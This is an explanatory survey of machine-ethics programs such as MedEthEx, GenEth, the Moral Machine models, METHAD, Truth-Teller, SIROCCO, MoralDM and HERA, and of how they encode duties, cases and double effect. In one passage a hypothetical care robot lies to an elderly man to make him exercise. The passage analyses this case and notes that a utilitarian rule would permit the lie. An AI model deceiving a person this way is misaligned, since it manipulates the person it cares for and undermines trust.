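The dilemma has 18 possible cases, because there are three levels of harm, three levels of benefit and two kinds of refusal. In the nine cases where the refusal is fully autonomous, the clauses always recommend accepting it. In the other nine, they recommend accepting it in the two where no harm and at most a small benefit is at stake, and trying again in the remaining seven. Four training cases were enough to settle all 18, but 18 is a very small number of cases, and the correct answers came from one book on medical decision-making and from the project's own ethicist.

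### Why the duties did not get fixed weights

A designer could instead give each duty a weight, multiply and add. Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx as working in this way, but Anderson and colleagues had rejected fixed weights as unable to capture how the duties relate. The training cases bear them out. Let n, b and a be the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. To accept the religious refusal, we need

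3a > 4n + 4b, so n + b < 0.75a.

The cancer patient's differences are 2, 2 and −2 in favour of trying again, so we also need

2n + 2b > 2a, so n + b > a.

No positive weights satisfy both conditions.

This result also depends on the scale, not only on the duties. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal has an advantage of 3 on autonomy, while accepting one that is not fully autonomous has an advantage of 2. If the designers had used 7 instead of 3, weights of n = 1.1, b = 0.6 and a = 1 would have produced all 18 answers. MedEthEx needed a more complicated rule partly because these two figures are only one point apart.

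### Letting an ethicist add duties

Anderson and colleagues chose the three duties and their ranges before MedEthEx learned anything. GenEth (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) instead starts with no duties. An ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter, scores them and says which act is preferable. The program infers from this whether there is a duty to maximise or minimise each feature.

One of GenEth's domains is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver changes into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist judges that the car should not interfere. Taking control and not interfering score the same on preventing a collision and on staying in lane, but not interfering scores 2 points higher on the driver's autonomy, which gives (0, 0, 2). GenEth starts with a rule under which every act is preferable to every other. It then raises the rule's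 minimum scores until the rule excludes the negative example, (0, 0, −2). In this case, a minimum of −1 on autonomy is enough.

In the next case the driver keeps drifting out of the lane for no visible reason, and the ethicist wants the car to take over. The difference is (0, 2, −2), which fails the autonomy minimum. GenEth therefore adds a separate clause that requires only an advantage of at least 1 in staying in lane.

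After six cases the rule had five clauses and fitted all six, but it may still contradict itself on other cases. One clause makes an act preferable if it is better at keeping the car in lane, whatever else is at stake. Another does the same for preventing imminent harm to people. Suppose a driver leaves the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and taking control would steer the car back. The car should take over under the lane clause but not under the harm clause. Anderson and Anderson call the rule's answers to untested cases provisional and expect further cases to refine it, which is reasonable, but someone has to think of cases like this one first.

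GenEth can, however, detect that its encoding is too poor. Suppose an ethicist scores the switch and push cases on harm and benefit alone. Acting kills Jack and saves five people, so it might score −2 and +2, while standing by scores 0 and −2. The difference is (−2, 4) in both cases. If the ethicist approves of diverting the trolley and disapproves of pushing Jack, GenEth detects a contradiction, because the same difference cannot make acting both preferable and not preferable. The ethicist must then change a verdict, widen a scale or name a new feature, such as using a person as a means.

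Guarini's network would have averaged the two labels without flagging the contradiction. GenEth's list of features can grow, which partly answers the particularist's objection to fixed lists. But the program can detect only that a feature is missing, and only if someone enters both cases. The ethicist has to work out which feature it is.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles by giving the same dilemmas to the program and to ethicists. They called this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal for comparing machines with people. They wrote 28 multiple-choice questions in four domains: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. A typical question described a situation, such as a driver slightly over the speed limit, and asked which act was preferable. Five ethicists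 answered, including the project's own.

They agreed with GenEth on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. All five agreed with it on 17 of the dilemmas, and a majority did on the other 11.

The project's ethicist agreed with the program on all 28 questions, as expected. Excluding that ethicist, agreement was 95 of 112, or 85%, with individual scores between 75% and 89%. Since each dilemma offered only two acts, guessing would have produced about 50% agreement.

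About 60% of the 28 questions were also training cases, and GenEth's rule must reproduce its training labels exactly. When an outside ethicist agrees with the rule on one of these cases, that is evidence that ethicists agree with one another, but not that the program can extend their judgements to a new case. Only about 11 questions tested whether it can.

Anderson and Anderson suggest that agreement would rise if they reworded the questions "to more pointedly reflect the ethical features involved", and they may well be right. The ethicists read a description and decided for themselves what mattered in it, while the program received scores. Rewording the questions would make the ethicists' task more like the program's, but the test would then be a weaker check on whether the scores were right.

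### Weights learned from people's choices

Other researchers have used scores that don't require an ethicist. The Moral Machine is an online survey about a driverless car whose brakes have failed. Each dilemma has two possible outcomes, and the respondent chooses who dies. There are twenty kinds of character, including girls, old men, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats, and some are crossing against the light. The survey collected roughly forty million decisions. It includes a version of the switch case, because the car can swerve from one group into another, but no push case, because nobody dies as a means of stopping the car.

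Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, encoded each outcome by counting the characters it would save and then converting the counts into attributes. An outcome that saves two old men and an old woman scores 3 for "old". The value of an outcome is a weighted sum,

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₈x₁₈,

where each x is an attribute's score and each w is the weight a person gives it. The probability of swerving depends on how much more that outcome is worth:

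P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_swerve − u_stay)).

If the outcomes are worth the same, the probability of swerving is 50%. It rises to 73% if swerving is worth 1 more, and to 95% if it is worth 3 more.

People differ in their weights, and each respondent answered only 13 questions in a session, too few to estimate 18 weights reliably. Kim and colleagues therefore used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the individual and the group together. It assumes that each person's weights come from a bell-shaped distribution around the group's average:

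wᵢ ~ Normal(w_group, Σ).

The table Σ records how much people vary on each attribute and which weights tend to rise and fall together. If the model has no data on how someone values doctors, it uses the group's average. If the data show that someone strongly favours infants, and people who favour infants also tend to favour pregnant women, the model raises its estimates of that person's weights for both.

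Kim and colleagues gave the model eight of each person's answers and tested it on the remaining five, in groups of 4 to 128 people. They plotted its accuracy as curves without stating percentages. The model did better than models that gave everyone the same weights and than one that learned each person's weights separately. It also had some success in predicting response times, which it was not trained on. Among 1,727 American respondents, people took longer over dilemmas where the model's prediction was close to 50%, which suggests that they found those dilemmas hard too.

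The model assumes that people's weights follow a bell-shaped distribution. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (2020) compared it with a neural network that makes no such assumption, and the network predicted better when the weights were skewed. The participants were simulated and made their choices by Kim and colleagues' formula, so the comparison doesn't show whether real people's values are skewed.

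A neural network trained on real answers gives a better idea of what a weighted sum misses. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used 15.2 million decisions about which of two groups of pedestrians a car should save. Their basic model adds up a value for each character in a group. An expanded model subtracts a penalty if saving the group requires the car to swerve, and another if the group is crossing illegally. The network received the same facts, encoded as 42 numbers, and could combine them in any way.

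| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Values for characters only | 71.9% |
| Values plus the two penalties | 75.6% |
| Values, penalties and features added by hand | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Majority answer to each dilemma, known in advance | 80.4% |

The last row shows the highest possible score for a program that makes one prediction per dilemma. Such a program must get some decisions wrong because people gave different answers to the same dilemma. An earlier analysis, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), found that counting every character equally predicted only 57.1% of decisions. The network predicted decisions better than the weighted sums only when trained on more than about 100,000 of them.

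One dilemma from that analysis shows how the weighted sum failed. A car is heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally, and it can swerve into a cat crossing legally. About 78% of people saved the woman. The network predicted 80% and the weighted sum 41%, because the penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. Respondents did not seem to add up the factors this way, and the traffic signal mattered much less when the choice was between a human and an animal.

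Agrawal and colleagues looked for the dilemmas where the weighted sum and the network differed most, worked out what those dilemmas had in common, and added it to the sum as a new feature. They used the network's predictions as a guide because the result for a single dilemma can be odd. In one dilemma, 99% of 649 people appeared to prefer killing four humans to killing a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas no more than 26% did.

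After adding "human against animal", the researchers had to add an exception for criminals. In a follow-up experiment, people saved criminals over dogs 11% to 28% less often than they saved other humans over dogs. The researchers also found that people held illegal crossing against a group of children less than against a similar group that included an adult. After four rounds of additions, the sum matched the network, and its features were still readable. As with GenEth, a person had to identify what was missing, but here a network's predictions, rather than an ethicist's sense of contradiction, indicated that something was missing.

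### A clinical adviser and a classifier of theories

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a program meant to advise on many kinds of medical dilemma, including treatment of minors, futile treatment and the end of life. The user gives it 20 inputs, including how much an intervention would lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, how likely that benefit is, what the side effects are, whether the patient can make decisions, and how closely any advance directive fits the situation.

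These inputs go into a small network whose nodes each have a meaning chosen by the designers, such as "autonomy". Each node adds up the weighted values it receives and maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, and the process repeats until the values settle. The output runs from 0, strongly against the intervention, to 1, strongly in favour. To find the weights, the program starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose outputs come closest to the labels, and combines and alters them over many generations.

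Meier and colleagues took 69 cases from published collections. Many came with a recommended solution, and for the rest their institute's ethics team supplied the decision that a clinical ethics committee would most likely reach. METHAD's recommendations matched these decisions on 92% of the training cases and 75% of the held-out cases. An accuracy of 75% is modest for a yes-or-no recommendation, though 69 cases are few for so many kinds of dilemma.

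METHAD performed worst on the dilemma MedEthEx was built for. When a competent patient refused a highly beneficial treatment, such as a Jehovah's Witness refusing blood, its output was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 too favourable to treating the patient. In most training cases a large benefit and small risks had justified the intervention, and the network had not learned that a competent refusal can override them. Meier and colleagues reduced the error by adding variants of cases in which autonomy decided the matter. MedEthEx handled such refusals correctly from the start, but it had a single number for full autonomy and a clause in which nothing else counts.

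Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, gave up the verdict of right or wrong. Their classifier reads an account of a dilemma and predicts which of 15 moral theories best fits the decision and the reasoning in it. The theories include act utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and the ethics of care. Its input has three parts:

- a list of 1,920 numbers that represents the text, produced by three language models
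- features of the case, such as the agent's intention, the severity of the consequences and the principles upheld or violated
- three scores, adding up to 1, for how far the case fits consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology (the family of theories based on duties), supplied by the language model DeepSeek V3

The benchmark has 450 cases, 30 for each theory. Most came from online forums, and the researchers assigned the theories with help from an expert. When they could not find enough cases for a theory, they used DeepSeek to generate more from a prompt that explained the theory.

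The classifier chose the labelled theory 88.9% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. Its accuracy was 85.6% without DeepSeek's scores and 77.8% with the text alone. Aijaz and colleagues conclude that the scores and the contextual features add moral structure that the text lacks. The evidence for this is thin. The published percentages are all consistent with a test set of 90 cases, in which the drop from 88.9% to 85.6% would be three cases. The generated cases may also be easier than real ones, because a story written to illustrate the ethics of care is likely to sound like it. DeepSeek wrote some of the cases and scored all of them, so the classifier may partly have learned how DeepSeek portrays each theory.

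### How much of the judgement is in the scores

One can object to all these programs that whoever assigns the scores has already made most of the moral judgments. We can measure how much this matters in MedEthEx by discarding the learned rule and the scores for harm and benefit, and using only the score for autonomy. If we accept every fully autonomous refusal and otherwise try again to change the patient's mind, we get the same answer as MedEthEx in 16 of the 18 cases.

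The autonomy score also depends on the judgment of the person who assigns it, who has to decide that a religious conviction leaves a refusal fully autonomous but resignation to life as an outcast does not. Anderson and colleagues' criteria include irrational fears and values that are likely to change, but people can disagree about which fears are irrational. A doctor who thought the religious patient had never seriously considered his beliefs might enter +1 instead of +2, and MedEthEx would then recommend that she try again to change his mind.

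The learned rule is still useful because it applies the same threshold every time, and its answers can be justified by citing the clause and the training case behind them. It also makes explicit a difference between harm and benefit that the ethicists had not written down. But in the antibiotic case, the person who entered the 2 had made the hard judgment before the rule was applied.

Anderson and Anderson reply that ethicists agree in many particular cases on which features are relevant and which act is right. They expect this agreement to extend to most of the areas where autonomous machines will work, and they think machines should not make decisions where experts truly disagree. They add that GenEth can show whether two ethicists disagree about which features matter, how strongly each is present, or how to weigh them.

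The reply is a reasonable defence of the scores' reliability, since it hardly matters who enters +2 if every competent ethicist would. But the Ethical Turing Test does not establish that they would, because the ethicists chose between acts and did not score anything. Two of them could both accept the religious refusal while one scored the harm as severe and the other as slight, because clause 1 ignores harm. A direct test would compare the scores that several ethicists independently gave the same cases.

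The existing evidence is also least favourable where the reply should be strongest. Anderson and colleagues chose medicine for MedEthEx partly because its ethicists agree more than those in other applied fields. Yet the most contested of the four domains in the Ethical Turing Test was reconsidering a refusal of treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx addresses. Anderson and Anderson point out that a machine is less likely to work alone in such a sensitive area.

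Even perfect agreement would leave the moral judgments to the ethicists. This may be acceptable for an adviser, since a health worker can enter the scores, and Anderson and colleagues give this as one reason for starting with advisers. A car that must decide by itself whether to take control has nobody to enter them, so it would have to work out a score for the driver's autonomy from its sensor data before it could apply GenEth's rule.

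Designers can reduce the problem by asking for plainer facts. The Moral Machine models use only inputs such as the number of old men on the crossing and whether the light is red, which people can record without moral expertise. METHAD falls in between because its users enter life expectancy rather than a degree of maleficence, but they also enter quality of life, which Meier and colleagues warn that outsiders tend to underestimate for people with disabilities.

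A program given plainer inputs has more to learn and needs more examples. MedEthEx could learn from four cases because its scores were already moral judgements. Agrawal and colleagues' network needed more than 100,000 decisions before it beat a simple sum, and it learned how the public chooses, which is a different standard from an ethicist's. Even with these plainer inputs, the survey's designers had decided that a character's sex, weight and social status might matter, and had left out what the characters had promised one another.

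## Comparing a case with stored cases

MedEthEx needs its cases only until it has learned a rule from them. Lawyers in common-law countries instead keep the old decisions and argue about which of them a new dispute most resembles. Casuistry is the same practice in ethics, judging a new case by its likeness to cases that people regard as settled.

According to *Case Repositories* (2023), theologians and lawyers used the word for this method between the fourteenth and seventeenth centuries, and modern scholars rejected the method because it could be manipulative. Medical ethicists revived it in the 1980s. McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, quote a version by the ethicist Carson Strong, which has five steps:

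1. Identify the principles and professional duties that bear on the situation.
2. List the possible actions.
3. Work out the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type can differ.
4. For each action, find a paradigm case, real or imagined, in which that action would be justified.
5. Decide which paradigm the new case is closest to.

Suppose the switch case is the paradigm for acting and the push case is the paradigm for holding back. In a new case, Jack is standing on a trapdoor above the track, and Jill can pull a lever that drops him in front of the trolley. This resembles the switch case because Jill pulls a lever without touching Jack, but it resembles the push case because his body stops the trolley. Step 5 cannot be completed until somebody has decided in step 3 how much each of these facts matters. So casuists don't need an exceptionless rule, but they do need a view about which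 similarities matter. In Guarini's network, similarity was a distance between hidden values, while the programs below compute it from facts and reasons that a person can read.

### Truth-Teller

Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley built Truth-Teller to make the kind of comparison that Strong's fifth step requires. It takes two cases in which somebody must decide whether to tell the truth, and describes how they are alike and how they differ. In one, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. In the other, Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that the star player is three months too old, and must decide whether to ignore it.

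The encoding of each case contains:

- the person who must decide, the person who would hear the truth, and anyone else affected
- the relations between them, from a hierarchy of about 80, with broader types such as "high trust" and "authority"
- the possible actions, which are telling the truth, not telling it and sometimes an alternative, such as confronting a father about his affair before telling the mother
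- the reasons for each action, from a hierarchy headed by fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm

The program first aligns the two cases by pairing similar reasons. It pairs Victor's reason to disclose his inexperience with Terry's reason to enforce the rules of the game because both come under fairness in the hierarchy. Terry's reason to set children an example of honesty has no match in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a difference.

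Next, the program compares the strength of the paired reasons. One reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more critical. It is also stronger if it rates higher on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and support from an ethical principle, and lower on none. Victor's fairness reason is stronger than Terry's because a lawyer owes a client more trust and duty than a coach owes the opposing players. This method needs no numerical weights, but it cannot rank two equally critical reasons if one rates higher on trust and the other on altruism.

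The program then selects the points worth reporting and writes them up in English, without recommending what Victor should do. For Victor and Terry, it gives reasons why each might have the stronger case for telling the truth. It also compares Victor with Josh, who must decide whether to give a murderer the address of the murderer's ex-wife. Her life depends on what Josh does, so the program reports that the two dilemmas are hard to compare.

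Five ethicists, including Strong, graded the program's texts on a scale of 1 to 10. McLaren and Ashley mixed in two comparisons written by a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor, without telling the ethicists which texts these were.

| Texts graded | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 20 random pairs of cases | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
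| People, 2 pairs of cases | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Program, Victor's case against 5 others | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Two of the program's 20 texts scored higher than the weaker of the two human texts on all three measures. McLaren and Ashley concede that two human texts are too few, and that the people and the program were not comparing the same pairs of cases. The grades measure how good a comparison seems to an ethicist, not whether it helps anyone decide.

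Several of the ethicists complained that the program's output never included "what if" questions. They also tended to question its more abstract matches. One doubted that "producing benefit" was an interesting link between gaining professional status and gaining money. The hierarchy has only four reasons at the top, so many quite different cases will match on at least one of them.

### SIROCCO

Truth-Teller compares two cases it is given. McLaren's later program SIROCCO takes one case and searches a library for relevant ones. The library comes from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body whose Board of Ethical Review gives opinions on how the society's code of ethics applies to particular situations. The board, which NSPE set up in 1954, has issued more than 650 opinions.

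The code requires engineers to put public safety first. That wording alone does not determine whether an engineer who finds a dangerous wall must warn the tenants when the owner has asked for confidentiality. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argues that experts close this gap by linking the principle to specific facts when they explain their decisions. Over many decisions, these links form an extensional definition, which defines the principle by its applications. McLaren and Ashley (2000) formed this hypothesis after studying hundreds of opinions by professional ethics boards.

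To make the links usable, SIROCCO needs the facts in a standard form. People write each case as a series of events in a restricted language. An invented example, in plain English, might be:

1. The engineer inspects a building for its owner.
2. The engineer discovers that a wall is dangerous.
3. The owner tells the engineer to keep the findings confidential.
4. The tenants ask the engineer whether the building is safe.
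5. The engineer does not mention the wall.

The order of events can change the judgement. If the engineer discovered the problem only after talking to the tenants, she did not conceal it from them in that conversation. McLaren and Ashley (2011) explain in *Can temporal representation and reasoning make a difference in automated legal reasoning?* that SIROCCO used this order to help determine whether somebody had violated a norm and whether two cases were alike at a deeper level.

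SIROCCO uses the board's links between provisions and facts to retrieve past cases and code provisions that may be relevant to a new case. Suppose the board had linked the duty of public safety to events 2 and 5. SIROCCO could then retrieve the same duty for a new case in which an engineer finds a faulty bridge support and stays silent, even if the case description never mentions safety.

McLaren tested the value of these links with an ablation experiment, which removes one part of a system to see how much worse it does. SIROCCO predicted the relevant provisions and cases better than a version of itself without the links, and better than a program that searched the full text of the cases. The ablation is better evidence for McLaren's hypothesis because it changes only the links. SIROCCO had another advantage over the text search, since a person had already restated each case in standard terms.

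McLaren and Ashley also tested whether recording the order of events improved retrieval, and found that it did not. The order could still matter morally. A precedent in which the engineer learned of the danger too late may be just as useful to read as one in which she knew all along, because the contrast shows what the duty depends on.

Like Truth-Teller, SIROCCO leaves the verdict to its user. Rauch (2025), in *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis*, notes that it was meant to assist people rather than to reach ethical judgements autonomously. This lets an engineer read a precedent, see that it depended on something absent from her own case, and ignore it. She can also see when two precedents conflict, which a single verdict would hide. Searching the whole library in the same way every time also partly addresses the old complaint that casuistry lets an advocate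 pick the convenient precedent, although whoever encodes the new case can still slant the search.

### MoralDM

Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, describe MoralDM, a program that does give verdicts. It is meant to choose as people do, including when they refuse to maximise the number of lives saved. In one of its scenarios, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp. Redirecting it to a larger camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants in the original psychological study tended not to redirect it.

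Psychologists explain such choices by sacred values, which people refuse to trade against other goods. MoralDM represents this refusal as reduced sensitivity to numbers. It first adds up the lives saved and lost, which gives 900 for redirecting the convoy and −900 for doing nothing. It then asks whether the two totals, A and B, are close, by the test

|A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|),

where k lies between 0 and 1. A higher k makes the program less sensitive to the difference, and the presence of a sacred value raises k. Three rules then produce a choice:

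- If no sacred value is involved, choose the option with the higher total.
- If a sacred value is involved and the totals are close, choose the option that does not violate it.
- If a sacred value is involved and the totals are far apart, choose the option with the higher total.

Dehghani and colleagues report that MoralDM treats 900 and −900 as close and leaves the convoy alone. Under the published formula, the two totals are not close even when k is 1, because their difference is 1,800 and the larger absolute value is 900. The program must have computed closeness differently, so it is hard to say exactly what the experiments tested.

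MoralDM also reasons by analogy. It aligns the new scenario with each stored one, giving more weight to shared structure, such as what causes what, than to surface details. It rejects weak matches and those whose totals compare differently from those in the new scenario, then adopts the choice that the most remaining cases support. The convoy matches a scenario about moving road-safety funds to an area where they would save 200 lives instead of 50. MoralDM had decided against moving the funds, so the analogy supports leaving the convoy alone. If the rules and the analogy disagree, the program follows the rules. If only one gives an answer, it uses that answer.

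MoralDM made the same choice as the participants on all eight scenarios, which came from two psychological studies. But Dehghani and colleagues used only scenarios in which people chose the option with the lower total, so a program that always chose that option would also have scored eight out of eight. The result shows that MoralDM can depart from maximising, but not that it can predict when people would.

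Another test used all twelve scenarios from one of the studies. MoralDM matched people's choices on 11, as did analogy alone, while the rules alone matched on 8, so here the rules added nothing to the score. The rules failed on a scenario about Israeli settlements, for instance, because nothing in the program identified the land as a sacred value. Comparison with other scenarios, such as one about a nature preserve, gave the right choice in three of the four cases where the rules failed.

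A further experiment varied the number of stored cases from one to seven. With more cases, the analogical part answered more often and gave more correct answers, but the share of wrong answers did not fall, ranging from 18% to 25%. MoralDM also compares each new case with every stored one. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, call this computationally intractable for a library on a human scale, and tested a version that uses a model of how people retrieve analogies from memory.

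MoralDM can represent a difference between the switch and push cases that Guarini's vocabulary could not. The totals are the same in both cases, 4 for acting and −4 for standing by, but the program also checks whether the agent intervenes on the source of the harm or on the person who suffers it. Jill acts on the trolley in the switch case and on Jack in the push case. Psychologists had found that people are more sensitive to the numbers when they act on the source of the harm, so a program that followed this finding would approve of switching more readily. Dehghani and colleagues describe their setting as less sensitive in that situation, which is presumably a mistake.

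### The work of encoding

All three programs depend on someone turning a story into a form the program can compare. *CBR in Context*, an overview of case-based reasoning in computing, calls this "case engineering". Where cases exist only as ordinary text, people have to decide what information a case must contain, define a way to represent it, and extract it from each text.

As with scores for duties, much of this work involves moral judgement. Victor's story is three sentences long and states no reasons. Someone had to think of the six that Truth-Teller's encoding lists, including goodwill that might bring future benefit and an unknown future harm to the client.

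Dehghani and colleagues say that encoding cases by hand is very time-consuming and requires substantial expertise. They also worry that researchers who write both the program and its cases may, even unintentionally, choose representations that make their examples work. MoralDM therefore translates stories into logic semi-automatically, after a person has rewritten them in simplified English. But in the twelve-scenario test, which gave the best evidence for analogy, the translator could not handle eight of the scenarios, so the researchers encoded those by hand, without the safeguard against biased encoding.

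SIROCCO's designers tried to make the work easier to share. McLaren and Ashley (1999) describe a web tool that helped people enter cases with some consistency. They also tested how much small variations in a description affected retrieval, which matters because two people will rarely describe a case exactly the same way.

A language model can now write most of a case's encoding. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) builds on SIROCCO with a system that extracts nine kinds of item from an engineering case, including roles, obligations, actions and events. For one opinion about an engineer's use of AI, it produced more than 130 items. The user edited five definitions, approved three new categories and adjusted one causal chain, which is far less work than writing the encoding from scratch. But the uploaded text included the board's analysis and conclusions, and one extracted item, that the engineer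 lacks competence in AI, is close to a verdict. A new case comes without a board's analysis, so the model would have to make such judgements itself.

In *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*, Rauch and Weber (2027) tested retrieval on 119 cases by checking whether the system found the precedents that the board had cited. The system found them at 3 to 8 times the rate of random selection, and did better than a method that compared whole sections of text. How useful that is depends on the random rate. If random selection found 5% of the cited precedents, the system would find 15% to 40%. The board's citations are also an imperfect standard, since retrieving a relevant precedent that the board overlooked would count as an error.

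## Encoding causes and intentions in logic

An ethicist using GenEth can separate the switch case from the push case by marking by hand whether someone is used as a means. Unlike the number of people on the track, whether the harm to Jack is a means depends on what causes what and on what Jill is trying to do. Several research groups have built programs that take these causes and intentions as input and compute whether a harm is a means.

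These programs apply the doctrine of double effect, a principle that goes back to Thomas Aquinas and that the philosopher Philippa Foot discussed in 1967 in the paper that introduced the trolley problem. It concerns acts with both good and bad effects. In the version that Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, give to a robot, an act is permissible if it meets five conditions:

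1. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent does not intend any bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The good consequences outweigh the bad ones.

On the usual reading, diverting the trolley meets all five conditions, and pushing Jack fails the fourth. In this form, the doctrine makes an act impermissible if it fails any one condition.

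### How closely people follow the doctrine

In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) presented trolley cases to about 5,000 website visitors and asked whether each act was morally permissible. In all four cases below, one person dies and five live.

| Case | The one person's role | Judged permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Denise turns the train onto a side track where a man is standing | Side effect | 89% |
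| Frank shoves a heavy man in front of the train | Means | 11% |
| Oscar turns the train towards a heavy object that will slow it, and a man is standing in front of the object | Side effect | 72% |
| Ned turns the train towards a heavy man whose body will slow it | Means | 56% |

Denise's case is the switch case, and Frank's is the push case. People's judgments of the two differ by 78 percentage points, but Frank also touches his victim and creates a new threat, while Denise redirects an existing one. Oscar and Ned both throw a switch, and their cases differ only in whether the man is used as a means. Judgments of these two cases differ by 16 points, so the distinction does influence people, but much less than the cases of Denise and Frank suggest.

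Most people also accepted what Ned did. A program that applied the doctrine strictly would call his act impermissible and disagree with the majority.

Awad and colleagues found the same order but different levels. Averaged across countries, 81% of respondents chose to sacrifice one person in the switch case, 72% in a case like Ned's, and 51% in the push case. The levels may differ because they asked what the man in the picture should do, not what was permissible, or because about a third of their volunteers were young, college-educated men. They also cite evidence that acceptance of pushing has risen over recent decades. A flat prohibition on pushing would have contradicted about half of these respondents.

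*The means/side-effect distinction in moral cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) is a meta-analysis of 101 studies with 24,058 participants. On average, people judged harms used as means more harshly than harms that were side effects, but the size of the difference depended mainly on whether the agent made personal contact with the victim.

This fits a contributory standard better than a total one. Using someone as a means seems to count against an act, but saving five people can outweigh it.

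Hauser and colleagues also asked people to justify their answers, and most could not give a reason that accounted for their judgements. The researchers suggest that people may apply the doctrine without knowing it. If so, a designer cannot find the rule by asking people what rule they use.

### Act trees

John Mikhail, who worked on that survey, compares moral judgement to grammar. Speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), he proposes that people unconsciously build a structured description of an act before they judge it.

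Mikhail draws this description as an act tree. The trunk runs from what the agent does with her body up to her goal, and side effects branch off it. In the switch case, Jill throws the switch, which turns the trolley and saves the five. The trolley hitting Jack is a branch. In the push case, the collision with Jack is part of the trunk. Jill pushes him into the trolley's path, the trolley hits him, and the impact stops it, which saves the five.

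Mikhail borrows much of his vocabulary from law. He separately defines what an agent brings about knowingly and what she brings about intentionally, and he states rules against homicide and battery (harmful contact with someone who has not consented). Jill commits battery as a means to her goal in the push case, while the battery in the switch case is a side effect.

An act tree can show what the agent knows and intends and the order of events, but a person has to draw it. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) call Mikhail's treatment of the doctrine one of the first careful ones, but say it is not formal enough for a computer to run.

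### The two cases as causal models

Lindner and colleagues wrote HERA, a runnable software library for robots. Its input is a causal model, which contains true-or-false variables, an equation for each consequence, a number for how good or bad each consequence is, and a list of what the agent intends. The published examples include the switch case but not the push case. The table applies the same definitions to both cases, with A for "Jill acts", J for "Jack dies" and F for "the five die".

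| | Switch case | Push case |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows | A → J and A → F | A → J → F |
| Equation for Jack | J := A | J := A |
| Equation for the five | F := not A | F := not J |
| Value of deaths | J = −1, F = −5 | J = −1, F = −5 |
| Value of survival | not J = +1, not F = +5 | not J = +1, not F = +5 |
| Jill intends | A, not F | A, not F |

In both models, J is true and F is false if Jill acts, while J is false and F is true if she stands by. HERA can still distinguish the models because it also computes what would happen if someone directly changed one variable.

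Under a but-for test, one thing is a cause of another if both are true and forcing the first to be false, while leaving the other equations alone, makes the second false too.

In the switch case, throwing the switch has a value of 0, so it meets condition 1. Jill intends to throw the switch and to keep the five alive. Neither is bad and the second is good, so the act meets conditions 2 and 3. To test condition 4, we set J to false while keeping A true, as if Jill diverted the trolley but Jack somehow survived. The equation for the five depends only on A, so they still live, which means Jack's death was not a means of saving them. The consequences add up to −1 + 5 = 4, which is more than zero, so the act also meets condition 5 and is permissible.

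In the push case, conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5 have the same results. But when we force J to be false, the equation F := not J makes F true, and the five die. The five survive only because Jack dies, so his death is a means, and the act is impermissible.

The same test also applies outside trolley cases. Lindner and colleagues describe a care robot that falsely tells an elderly man it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. The false belief motivates him to exercise, and he becomes healthy. He would not have become healthy without the false belief, so the lie fails condition 4, although a utilitarian rule in the same library permits it. The robot can also explain its verdict, here by stating that lying "would mean to utilize a bad means".

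### Jack's death or Jack's body

The push model above contains a questionable equation. F := not J means that the five survive only if Jack dies, but his body stops the trolley whether he dies or not. A more faithful model has a fourth variable, B, for "Jack's body blocks the trolley":

B := A, J := B, F := not B.

In this more accurate model, forcing J to be false means that Jack is hit but lives. B is still true, the trolley still stops, and the five still survive. Jack's death is no longer a means, so the act meets all five conditions and HERA would permit pushing him, the verdict that the doctrine is famous for avoiding.

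Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. The death is so close to the means that it seems absurd to call it a side effect, yet Jill doesn't strictly need the death. One fix is to give B a negative value too, because being hit by a trolley is itself a harm. Pushing then fails condition 4 again. Diverting the trolley still passes, since the five would survive even if the trolley missed Jack. This is in effect Mikhail's solution, because his rule against battery makes the collision bad whether or not it kills.

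The repair is sensible, but a designer has to know that it is needed. Nothing in the logic shows that B should have a negative number, and if B were given a zero, the program would produce a valid proof that Jill may push Jack.

### Simulating the events

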